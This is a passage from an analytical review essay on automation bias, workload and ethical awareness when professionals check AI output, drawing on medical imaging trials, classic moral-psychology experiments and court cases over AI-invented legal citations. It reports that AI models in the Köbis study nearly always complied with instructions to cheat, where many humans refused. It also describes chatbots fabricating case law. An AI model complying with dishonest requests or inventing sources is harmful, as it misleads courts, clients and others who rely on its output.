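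They also give every mistake equal weight. A hospital might well accept one more missed tear in exchange for eleven other corrections, but an employer whose staff check for rare, disastrous errors should look at the last two columns first.

Clinicians with less relevant expertise gained more from the AI, but it also misled them more often. With the AI, sports medicine experts went from 96.5% to 98.2%, and it misled each of them on an average of 1.6 scans out of 200. Orthopaedic doctors without that training went from 79.0% to 95.5%, and it misled each of them on an average of 4.5 scans. Their average reading time also fell from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds per scan, while the experts' stayed about the same.

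Wang and colleagues showed clinicians the AI's confidence on screen and warned them beforehand not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses. The AI still misled them most often when its stated confidence was only 25%. In interviews afterwards with 20 of the clinicians, none thought the AI had misled them, and one explained that "the mistakes of the AI are obvious."

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the system hid its diagnosis whenever it was more likely to mislead a reader than to correct one. Hiding it for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 55 of the 132 misleading cases and lost 27 of the 833 corrections, reducing total mistakes by 8.6%. The researchers calculated this from the two rounds of readings without running a third. They also chose and tested the cut-off on the same readings, so the benefit would probably be smaller on a new set of scans.

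### Confidence after a wrong answer

The interviews and Ong and colleagues' experiment with difficult eye cases both suggest that people don't know when an AI has misled them, so they can't tell which cases to recheck. In the experiment, AI help left clinicians more confident and less burdened even when it had led them to a wrong answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes the same changes in clinicians who started with a wrong answer and kept it. Overall, the clinicians' calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy, got worse.

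Suppose a clinic asks its doctors to get a second opinion on any case they feel unsure about, then introduces an AI tool that makes them feel surer. The doctors would send fewer cases for review, and the cases they didn't send might include those in which the AI had led them to abandon the right answer. The clinic would catch fewer errors even though every doctor still followed the rule.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes a similar pattern among trainee radiologists, who classified mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI's output. The trainees changed their classification in 9.7% of readings but their confidence in 19.2%, and their confidence rose much more often than it fell. However, no group reassessed the images without AI, and people may grow more confident just from looking at something twice.

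### Why mammography screening improved with AI

Radiologists reading mammograms have had some of the worst results with AI and some of the best. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives figures from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

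The best evidence on the other side is a Swedish trial in ordinary screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

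Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the standard arrangement. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result, so the radiologists with AI raised no more false alarms. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, interim results had also shown a 44% reduction in screen-reading workload with AI.

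The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due (or within two years of a woman's last screening). There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This 12% difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI screening was not appreciably worse.

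The rise in detection is a little less impressive when compared with the fall in interval cancers. The percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still be valuable, but the higher detection rate is not evidence that the standard readers had missed something urgent. Even so, the AI group did at least as well on all these measures, with much less reading. No laboratory experiment on automation bias provides evidence of that quality about real patients.

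The Swedish workflow may have done so much better than Dratsch's experiment would suggest partly because its AI was a real tool, while Dratsch and colleagues made their simulated one wrong on 30% of the later mammograms. A radiologist who follows a good tool most of the time will usually be right to do so.

The two studies also used AI differently. Dratsch's readers saw a proposed category for the whole mammogram, which they could accept or reject. In Sweden, the AI partly determined how many people read each mammogram, but a radiologist always read it. If the AI wrongly sent a healthy woman's mammogram to two readers, this mainly wasted a few minutes of somebody's time.

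Verification complexity was low as well. The evidence against a wrong suggestion is in the mammogram, which the radiologist has to look at anyway, so nobody needs to open a separate file. (Dratsch's readers had the image in front of them too, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

Finally, the AI seems to have assigned second readers to the mammograms where they were most useful. In standard screening, two readers examine each mammogram. If each mammogram instead had either one or two readers, a 44% cut in readings means that about 88% had one and 12% had two. This estimate ignores any extra readings to settle disagreements. Most women in screening don't have breast cancer, so most second readings in standard screening confirm that a healthy woman is healthy.

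The trial compared the two arrangements as wholes, so it can't show which of these features mattered. It also doesn't give a catch rate. Radiologists could have become worse at finding the cancers that the AI missed, even though they found more cancers overall. In an invented example with 100 cancers, the AI flags 85. Without the AI, radiologists find 65 of those 85 and 9 of the other 15, or 74 in total. With it, they find 76 of the flagged cancers but only 5 of the others, or 81 in total. Detection rises by about as much as in Sweden, but the catch rate for the AI's misses falls from 60% to 33%.

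Another trial outside the laboratory found little sign that doctors copy what an AI gives them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to distinguish the notes of physicians whose consultations had chatbot support from the notes of those without it. They did little better than guessing, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is weaker evidence that physicians catch errors, because if the chatbot mostly suggested what they would have written anyway, the notes would look alike whether or not anyone had checked its suggestions.

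### Whether load explains the missed errors

In the main studies here, only Ong and colleagues are known to have asked participants how burdened they felt. Shi and colleagues recorded raters' confidence and how long they took, and Wang and colleagues recorded reading time. The physician trial's main outcomes were diagnosis scores. The Swedish figure of 44% describes how much reading the radiologists had to do, not how demanding they found it. None of these studies tested whether people caught fewer errors in the same AI output under high load than under low load.

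A low catch rate could have many causes besides cognitive overload. The questions may just be hard. Even without AI help, Shi and colleagues' raters correctly answered only about 37% of the questions that Sonnet had missed, so the help can't explain the other 63%. Accuracy fell to 20.6% with AI help, but persuasive rationales or a lack of effort could explain that drop as well as overload could.

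Lack of knowledge may also explain why people miss AI errors. The knee AI most often misled the doctors who knew least about the injury. These doctors also saved the most time, perhaps because they put in less effort, or perhaps just because a suggested diagnosis saves more time for someone who would otherwise have to puzzle over the scan. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because time was its only measure of effort.

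Time spent on a task is a poor measure of cognitive load or effort. Shi and colleagues found that raters sometimes took much longer in one condition than in another without becoming more accurate. A slow rater may be overloaded, checking carefully, or taking a break.

Ong's clinicians felt less burdened when the AI misled them, which, like the prescribing experiment, is evidence against the simplest version of the overload explanation. But they also felt less burdened when the AI helped them, so a low burden was a sign that they had used the AI, not that it had made an error.

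Only the Swedish trial fits the idea that a lighter workload improves checking, because its radiologists found more cancers while reading 44% less. But they also had an AI to help them find cancers, which may fully explain the improvement. Researchers would need a third group, with the same reduced workload but no AI, to separate the two effects.

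## What ethical awareness changes and how it interacts with load

A professional may have the time, knowledge and attention to check an AI output and still skip the check because it never occurs to her that anyone is relying on it. Greater ethical awareness might fix this, but it won't necessarily lead to better checking, because people often fail to do what they know they owe others, particularly when they are busy.

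### From noticing to acting

The psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components. A person notices that a situation raises a moral issue, judges what would be right, gives that priority over other things they want, and carries it out. Ethical awareness is the first component, and a failure at any of the other three can stop a person from acting on it.

Two invented cases show how. The analyst with the sales report is about to paste her client's confidential spreadsheet into a public chatbot. A nurse at the end of a shift has an AI-generated summary that leaves out a patient's bad reaction to penicillin. He can pass the summary on as it is or check it against the patient's record first.

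| Step that fails | The analyst | The nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | She sees a formatting job, and confidentiality never crosses her mind | He sees paperwork, and doesn't think about who will rely on it |
| Judging | She decides that deleting the client's name is enough, although the branch addresses give it away | He decides that the hospital approved the tool, so checking it isn't his job |
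| Giving priority | She knows she shouldn't, but the report is due on Friday | He knows he should open the record, but his replacement is waiting |
| Carrying through | She tries the firm's approved tool, can't get it to open the file, and goes back to the chatbot | He opens the record and misses the reaction among forty pages of notes |

In every row, the data leave the firm and the faulty summary reaches the next shift, even though both people are ethically aware in three of the four rows. A talk about confidentiality might help the analyst in the first row, and perhaps in the second. It wouldn't help her in the last row, where she needs a tool that opens spreadsheets. The nurse in the last row did what a conscientious nurse would do but missed the fault because of the verification complexity, so his failure isn't really a moral one.

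The steps needn't happen in this order, and Rest thought they interact. For example, an analyst with a deadline has a reason not to wonder about confidentiality, because the answer could delay her by an afternoon. She may then honestly report that the question never occurred to her.

Moral judgement alone predicts behaviour rather weakly. Reviews have found that measures of it explain roughly 10 to 15% of the variation in how people behave. Some of the remaining variation is surely measurement error, but the other steps and a person's situation could still explain much of it.

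### Four decisions that awareness could affect

Awareness could change a professional's use of AI at four points. The interviews that Alami and colleagues held at a Danish software company include an example of each:

- Whether to use AI at all. A project manager had heard colleagues say that they didn't know what the rules allowed, so they did nothing.
- What data to give it. A senior engineer removed much of the data before using a cloud-based tool, and used it more or less as an advanced search engine.
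- How to check the output. The same engineer read results line by line because he was accountable for them.
- Whether to tell anyone. Some staff kept quiet about how they used AI, either because they feared colleagues' judgement or because they weren't sure it was permitted.

Only the third decision directly affects whether people catch errors, and the others can work against it. A tool given very little data may produce output that needs more correction. If the analyst hides her use of AI, the colleague who receives her draft won't know to check it as AI output.

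People can also be aware of one duty while overlooking another. An analyst who has just taken a privacy course might carefully protect the data in a spreadsheet but never consider how a wrong growth figure would affect the client. Her manager therefore can't infer much about her checking from the fact that she is "ethically aware". Awareness of the client's losses in particular would matter more, because under the checking rule a check can be worth making when those losses are counted, even if it isn't when only her own are.

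Some of the caution in the Danish interviews also had little to do with ethics. One interviewee refused to connect AI tools directly to other systems, saying they did not want to be fired. Fear of dismissal and concern for a patient or taxpayer can easily lead to the same check. But an employee motivated by fear might see no reason to check when nobody would trace the error back to them.

### What surveys of ethical awareness show

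Most research on awareness of AI ethics consists of questionnaires, and students fill in most of them. *The Mediating Role of AI Ethics Awareness* (Berdida, Alhudaib and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 765 nursing students at four colleges in Saudi Arabia. Students who scored higher on awareness of AI ethics also reported using AI more. The standardised coefficient was 0.41 (0 means no relationship), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.84, so the true link could be anywhere from almost nothing to strong.

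Ethics awareness was also very hard to separate from favourable attitudes to AI in this survey. The coefficient linking the two was 0.84, so the students who liked AI were largely the same ones who scored as ethically aware. The outcome was how much students thought they used AI, not whether they used it responsibly, so a student who pasted patient notes into a chatbot every day would score high.

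León Luyo, Marquez-Yauri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI*, measured an outcome closer to good conduct. They asked 820 undergraduates in Peru whether they followed the rules on AI, verified its output and disclosed its contribution. Students with higher AI literacy, which included the ability to assess ethical implications, reported more responsible use. Self-regulated learning, meaning students' habits of setting goals and monitoring their own work, accounted for about half of this association.

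The survey also measured technostress, the strain people feel when technology demands more than they can cope with. Self-regulation had a weaker link with responsible use among stressed students, although they regulated their learning no less than others. The indirect association between literacy and responsible use fell from 0.344 at low technostress to 0.111 at high technostress, and among the most stressed students it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this if strain interferes with Rest's last two steps but not the earlier ones. It is probably the best survey evidence that load and good intentions interact. But technostress is a feeling about technology, not a measure of load during a task, and León Luyo and colleagues note that they inspected no assignments and that all their estimates are associations.

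Neither survey can show that awareness improves anyone's work. Participants answered each survey only once, so the influence could run the other way, with heavy users meeting more ethical problems and learning to recognise them. Diligent people might score well on everything, as might people who tend to give the approved answer to items such as "I verify AI content". Researchers can adjust for some of this statistically, but self-reports can't establish whether a student opened a source.

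Students also differ from professionals in who is harmed by an AI error. A student who hands one in usually loses marks, whereas a nurse who passes one on may cause a patient to be wrongly given penicillin. The questions in the student surveys are mostly about obeying academic rules, which is different from noticing that another person could be hurt.

A few student studies measure more than opinions. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding university students' AI ethical decision-making in academic contexts*, gave 1,106 Chinese undergraduates scenarios about AI and academic integrity and scored the quality of their choices. Students who reported more ethics teaching, or more ethical prompts from their AI tools, scored higher. Both links were slightly stronger among students who were better at weighing several considerations at once. Scoring choices is better than asking students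 how ethical they are, but a scenario about academic integrity makes it fairly obvious that there is an ethical issue, so it largely skips the first step of noticing one. Choosing well in a scenario also doesn't take the extra time that it would at work.

Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, came closest to measuring whether people catch errors. They developed a 13-item questionnaire on three tendencies, namely verifying AI output, wanting to understand how AI works, and reflecting on the wider consequences of relying on it. In the last of their six studies, people with higher scores used more ways of verifying and judged more accurately whether a chatbot's statements were true. Only the third tendency resembles ethical awareness, though. The overall result may mean little more than that people who say they check do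 in fact check. (That is still worth knowing, given how often this field has to take people's word for it.)

These associations can also vary between samples. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive capability and behavioral exposure in generative AI use*, ran the same analysis on two groups of students. In the first group of 407, students who felt more familiar with AI reported less behaviour that put academic integrity at risk. In the second group of 228, the relationships were much weaker and mostly not significant. Many surveys in this area have only one sample, so readers can't tell whether the results would hold in another.

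### Surveys of practising professionals

Researchers have also surveyed working clinicians, but mainly about their attitudes. *Ethical and Practical Considerations of Physicians and Nurses on Integrating Artificial Intelligence* covers 295 physicians and 105 nurses in Saudi Arabia. Of these 400 people, 284 said they were aware of potential concerns about AI, 298 were willing to use it in practice, and 136 never used it. These totals don't show whether the clinicians who were aware of concerns were also the ones who never used AI, since the number in both groups could be anywhere from 20 to 136.

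According to *The role of digital literacy and ethical awareness in nurses' acceptance*, earlier studies found that many nurses recognise the ethical issues AI raises but vary in how well they understand them and how prepared they are to act. It also says that technically proficient nurses may reject a tool because they find it ethically problematic. So awareness could go with less use of AI among these nurses, while it went with more use among the Saudi students. Both could be true, because a person who knows the risks may avoid a bad tool and feel comfortable with a good one. In that case, we can't judge how well awareness is working by the amount of use.

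Training can apparently raise ethical awareness among working nurses. *Development and Effects of a Metaverse-Based Generative AI Nursing Informatics Competency Education* reports that awareness improved after nurses discussed realistic cases about privacy, bias and accountability, but it treats this finding as a source of hypotheses rather than a firm result. Even a firm result would cover only awareness, Rest's first step, and wouldn't show whether these nurses catch more errors.

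### What hurry did to the Good Samaritan

In December 1970, Darley and Batson ran the classic experiment on whether load reduces moral attention, reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). They asked students at a theological seminary in Princeton to give a short talk in a building next door. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials walk past a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a traveller then stops to help him. Others were to talk about careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told each student that he was late, that he was expected right away, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student went through an alley where a man sat slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

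Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those who thought they were late. Hurry had a statistically significant effect, but the topic of the talk did not. Several students on their way to discuss the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

In Darley and Batson's study, 10 of the 19 students with the parable helped (53%), compared with 6 of the 21 with the careers talk (29%). By a rough calculation, the topic's plausible effect ranges from a 6-point decrease in the percentage of students who helped to a 54-point increase. Darley and Batson would have needed about 60 students for each topic to reliably detect a true gap of 24 points. Their results therefore don't show that thinking about ethics does nothing, although people tend to remember the study as proof of that.

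Helping scores run from 0, for a student who didn't notice that the man might need help, to 5, for one who refused to leave him. The numbers of students in brackets follow from the published averages.

| | Time to spare | Expected now | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Samaritan talk | 3.8 (5) | 2.0 (10) | 1.0 (4) |
| Careers talk | 1.7 (3) | 1.7 (12) | 0.5 (6) |

Among students with time to spare, those with the parable scored about two points higher. Among late students, the gap was half a point. This pattern is only a hypothesis, because the first comparison is between five students and three, and the statistical test for an interaction was far from significant. If it were real, it would mean that moral reminders work on people who have time to act on them and mostly fail on people who don't, which a manager would want to know before buying an ethics course for an overworked team.

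Darley and Batson also talked to the students afterwards. Almost all of the hurried ones remembered the man and, on reflection, thought he might have needed help. Some said they hadn't realized they had an ethical decision to make when they passed him, so hurry had interfered with their noticing it. Others arrived anxious and upset, apparently because they had seen the problem and decided to keep going.

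That second group suggests that the students were conflicted rather than callous. They were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, so they had two people to help and could help only one on time. Deadlines at work often create the same conflict. An analyst's report is due on Friday because the client needs it then. If she skips a check to deliver on time, she is putting one thing she owes the client ahead of another.

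The experiment also tested hurry, which is different from cognitive load. The late students had less time than the others but no more to remember or work out, so the results provide some evidence about deadlines but little about working memory.

### Load and honesty

Later experiments used more precise cognitive loads and much smaller moral problems. In the usual task, people roll a die privately and earn more money for reporting a higher number. No one can tell whether a given person lied, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher average across many rolls shows that some people did.

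Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, had people remember a string of letters while they rolled. In the first experiment, 40 participants made 90 rolls each with strings of two, five or eight letters, and they cheated less when the string was longer. They may have done so because they earned money for a roll only if they also remembered the letter correctly, so lying paid less when they were likely to forget. In the second experiment, Reis and colleagues removed this motive by tying the bonus to overall memory performance, and load still reduced cheating. A third experiment did not support the prediction.

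They favour the explanation that honesty is automatic and lying takes mental work. Other researchers think that temptation is automatic and people need spare mental capacity to resist it, and they have experiments in which load or exhaustion increased cheating. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, a review, points out that it isn't clear how to interpret signs of strain in people who lie, because lying may require more mental resources or people with heavier workloads may be more likely to lie.

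One proposed explanation for the conflicting results is that people under pressure cheat more when the loss falls on something abstract, like a research budget, and less when it falls on a particular person. A 2019 meta-analysis partly supported this. Manipulations that made people rely on intuition increased cheating against abstract victims but had no significant effect when the victim was concrete. However, the literature shows signs of publication bias, and many of the experiments used techniques that have since replicated poorly.

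Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, tested the idea in a preregistered experiment with 764 participants in China. Half had 13 seconds to roll three dice and report the first, and the rest had no time limit. Half of all participants believed their earnings would come out of another participant's share.

| Share who cheated | Time pressure | No time limit |
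|---|---|---|
| Another participant would lose | 31% | 29% |
| No other participant involved | 23% | 20% |

Time pressure made no significant difference to cheating with either kind of victim. People cheated somewhat more when another participant would lose, which contradicts the theory and earlier results. Perhaps splitting a fixed sum with a stranger made the task feel like a contest.

But the time pressure was mild. Participants under pressure finished in 10.4 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for the others, and the two groups' ratings of how much the pressure affected them differed by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Based on the published rates, time pressure could plausibly have reduced cheating by as much as 4 percentage points or increased it by as much as 8. This is decent evidence that a few seconds' hurry doesn't have a large effect, but it is little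 evidence of how a nurse would behave in the eleventh hour of a shift.

Even if psychologists settled this question, the answer might not apply to checking AI output. Honesty is easy in the dice task because a person only has to report the number in front of them, whereas checking an AI draft takes more effort than accepting it. Load could therefore make the analyst less likely to invent a growth figure but more likely to pass on one that the AI invented. Failing to check a draft is more like walking past a man in a doorway than lying about a die roll, because the harm comes from not acting.

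### Delegating the dishonest part

Using AI may also change how moral a decision feels, regardless of cognitive load. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people either reported ten die rolls themselves or had a machine report for them. They earned more when higher numbers were reported, although always reporting a six gained them only about 25 cents on average.

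Among people who reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, the share depended on how they gave their instructions. When they wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", about 75% were honest. When they chose among three sets of example data to train the machine on, about 50% were honest. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose pure accuracy. The results were similar when people could choose whether to delegate.

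Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the moral discomfort of writing an explicit instruction to cheat, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Turning a dial towards profit has the same result without spelling out the lie. The dial set a strict standard for honesty, since only one of its seven positions counted as honest and a person one notch away counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories.

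In Rest's terms, people who delegated this way could still know what was right, but the interface made it easier to give that knowledge less priority. The interface may also have made the ethical issue harder to notice. The experiments can't separate these two effects.

Professionals mostly instruct AI in ordinary language, and the results for that kind of instruction were less alarming. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a human and for a machine, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the figure for explicit rules. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. About half of the humans who received a request to cheat fully refused, even though obeying would have earned them money, while the AI models nearly always complied. The study tested GPT-4 and other models of its time, which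 much newer ones have replaced, so the exact rates may be out of date.

A person's refusal is a kind of check, and it is lost when the work goes to a machine that complies. If the analyst asks a junior colleague to "make the north look as strong as you can", the colleague may ask what she means. An AI assistant may produce the 14% without asking. She didn't ask for a false figure, but she would then have one that suits her and little reason to open the spreadsheet and check it. None of these experiments tested whether people check an output less carefully when its errors favour them, but they probably do.

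Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people more prosocial in a game where a group must cooperate to avoid a shared loss. However, the same paper describes research in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person. The effect seems to depend on what people delegate, and to some extent on whether they are dealing with another person.

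### When awareness makes the work heavier

Ethical awareness can also affect cognitive load. At the Danish company, all ten software engineers whom Alami and colleagues interviewed expressed anxiety about being accountable for AI output, and seven described a heavier cognitive load. The company makes software for public health, government and taxation, where a fault can harm members of the public. One engineer was planning to have an AI propose solutions for a task in an area he didn't know. This eased his stress about not knowing how to do the task, but he worried about whether the result would work and whether he could vouch for it. "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong," he said. Another said the work would go much faster if engineers weren't responsible for the code.

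Alami and colleagues conclude that accountability anxiety translates into cognitive load, because engineers who must answer for code question and verify it until they feel able to answer for it. They say this is not a causal claim, and their caution is justified. The interviewers asked people how they experienced being responsible for code they had not written, which invites an answer about anxiety. The count of ten out of ten includes anyone who raised the subject even once. The engineer who read everything line by line also gave a second reason for working harder, that AI lets people do more and so they feel they ought to.

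Still, the mechanism is plausible. An engineer who thinks about the taxpayers affected by the code will read more of it, which takes effort. In this case the extra load is a sign that ethical awareness is having its intended effect, and the company would be wrong to treat it as a wellbeing problem and tell its engineers to relax.

Some of the load was less useful. The company had no complete policy on AI use, so staff had to work out for themselves what was allowed. An engineer who spends ten minutes wondering whether she may paste in a log file hasn't verified anything in that time. Clear rules would free her attention without making her less careful.

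When time is fixed, more careful checking can let more errors through, even if it finds more of the errors in the drafts it covers. In an invented example, the analyst has 20 drafts a day, each with one error, and two hours for checking. An ordinary check takes 12 minutes and finds 60% of errors, so she checks 10 drafts and catches 6 errors. After a talk about how wrong figures harm clients, she resolves to read every line. Each check now takes 24 minutes and finds 80% of errors, so she checks only 5 drafts and catches 4 errors. She works as long as before, probably feels more tired, and misses two more errors. Her firm would benefit from her extra care only if it gave her more time or fewer drafts.

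### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No experiment appears to vary both cognitive load and ethical awareness while people check AI output. Darley and Batson crossed hurry with a moral reminder, but their study had only 40 students and no automation. Cheng and colleagues crossed time pressure with the kind of victim in a dice game. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, participants received recommendations from a human, an AI or an AI that gave its reasoning. The researchers expected this to create inner conflict that would show up as higher load, but NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. They measured load but didn't vary it, and the comparison involved about 80 people, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

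The missing experiment would have nurses check AI-generated summaries containing planted errors. Half the nurses, chosen at random, would first read about a patient harmed by a wrong summary. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would have to check twice as many summaries in the same time. The researchers would track which parts of the patient record each nurse opened and which errors she recognised. Afterwards, they would ask whether she had thought about the patients. Otherwise, if the story made no difference, they couldn't tell whether the nurses had ignored the reminder or never noticed it.

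Three quite different results are plausible. In the invented catch rates below, load costs nurses without the reminder the same amount each time.

| | Light load, no reminder | Light load, reminder | Heavy load, no reminder | Heavy load, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness needs spare capacity | 50% | 65% | 35% | 37% |
| Awareness protects against load | 50% | 55% | 35% | 53% |
| Awareness overloads busy people | 50% | 65% | 35% | 28% |

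Darley and Batson's averages weakly suggest the pattern in the first row. An employer who accepted this pattern would reduce workloads before paying for ethics training. The pattern in the second row would justify training the busiest staff first, but under the third, doing so would be harmful.

Telling these apart takes many participants. Detecting an interaction generally takes about four times as many as detecting a simple difference of the same size, and Cheng and colleagues calculated that they needed 763 for theirs. Hundreds of working nurses are much harder to recruit than hundreds of students with smartphones, which may be why nobody has run the experiment. Having each nurse check many summaries would help, because each participant would then supply more than one yes-or-no answer.

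## Warnings, professional duties and accountability for checking

Nobody seems to have tested whether ethical awareness holds up under a heavy workload, but researchers have tried simpler ways of getting people to check. They have warned people that a system makes mistakes, told them they are responsible for the result, and led them to expect to justify their checking to a manager. Courts and professional bodies have given lawyers similar messages since 2023, and some lawyers have also been fined.

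### Lawyers who knew the rule

Lawyers' duty to check their work long predates AI. In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing, and by signing they vouch for its legal arguments. In 2024 the American Bar Association, the largest professional body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how existing duties apply to generative AI. It covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty towards courts, supervision and fees.

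Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes two of the opinion's more specific statements. Lawyers who manage a firm "must establish clear policies" on which uses of AI the firm permits, and the amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task". Varying the amount of verification is sensible, since checking is more valuable when errors are more likely or would do more harm, but this guidance gives a busy lawyer no way to judge when she has checked enough.

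The best-known failure came a year before the opinion. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a submission citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers stood by the citations when the other side and the court questioned them, and handed in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Looking up the cases in a court's records would have shown within minutes that they did not exist. In June 2023 the judge found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

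When the story was reported around the world, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would keep many lawyers from making similar mistakes, but by May 2025 he was calling that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). Courts have also lost patience. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse".

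In January 2026, the defendants in a Delaware dispute over legal fees told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions, according to the Court of Chancery's ruling in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. Ignorance wasn't the problem, since the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the AI search tool he used on the brief (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training in AI ethics.

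He left the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the cases himself. After the defendants objected, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases said. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. It didn't require him to take an ethics course, because he had already completed several and led the firm's internal training.

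This lawyer surely knew that AI can invent law, so in Rest's model he failed at a later step than noticing the ethical problem. One case can't show how many errors the training prevented among his colleagues. But another course seems unlikely to have helped him, while opening the cited cases would have.

### Why the number of cases isn't an error rate

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 to find out whether invented legal material was a problem. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill counted the US entries that involve lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. This increase does not necessarily mean that lawyers check less than they used to, or that all the warnings have failed.

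The count can't support either conclusion. An entry is usually a decision in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material. Most entries involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out, and they don't have a lawyer's professional duties. For lawyers alone, the number of entries is roughly a product of three quantities:

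entries = filings prepared with AI × share with invented material × share of those that reach the database

An error rate is the middle quantity. To calculate it, somebody would need to know the other two, and nobody does. In this invented example, the entries quadruple while the error rate halves:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with invented material | 1% | 0.5% |
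| Share of those that reach the database | 5% | 10% |
| Entries | 50 | 200 |

Both unknown quantities have probably risen. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints that showed AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. The US entries involving lawyers rose about 26-fold between those years. If Santa Clara were typical, entries would have grown roughly four times as much as the use of AI. Even then, lawyers might not have become more careless, because judges and opponents have learned to look for fake cases.

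Even this denominator is unreliable. Complaints usually cite fewer cases than the briefs that follow, so they are the wrong documents to count. Detecting AI-written text is also difficult. When the Stanford researchers moved one detector's threshold, the share of a sample it flagged rose from about 10% to about 98%, so they calibrated their estimates against documented cases. *The New Pro Se* (2026) offers a similar partial denominator. In the kinds of federal case it examined, 13.9% of recent complaints filed by people without lawyers (excluding standard forms) looked AI-written.

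The database's quarterly count has recently fallen. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline, and he may well be right. But the fourth quarter had more than five weeks left when Robert reported its count, and a database that relies partly on referrals takes a while to include the latest decisions. A fall in the count also depends on the same three factors as a rise.

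Misdescriptions of real cases are also probably less likely to reach the database than invented cases, because they are much harder to check. A court can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support a lawyer's claim. If AI tools now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of database entries could fall faster than the number of errors.

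Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, calls them a significant issue. Lee, a barrister, knew of two or three UK incidents in February 2025 and had collected 100 by October 2026. Both views can fit the same facts, since 2,334 cases are very few compared with the number of documents courts receive, but still far more than judges would want. Lee attributes 64% of his entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, but warns that these figures don't show which group makes more mistakes.

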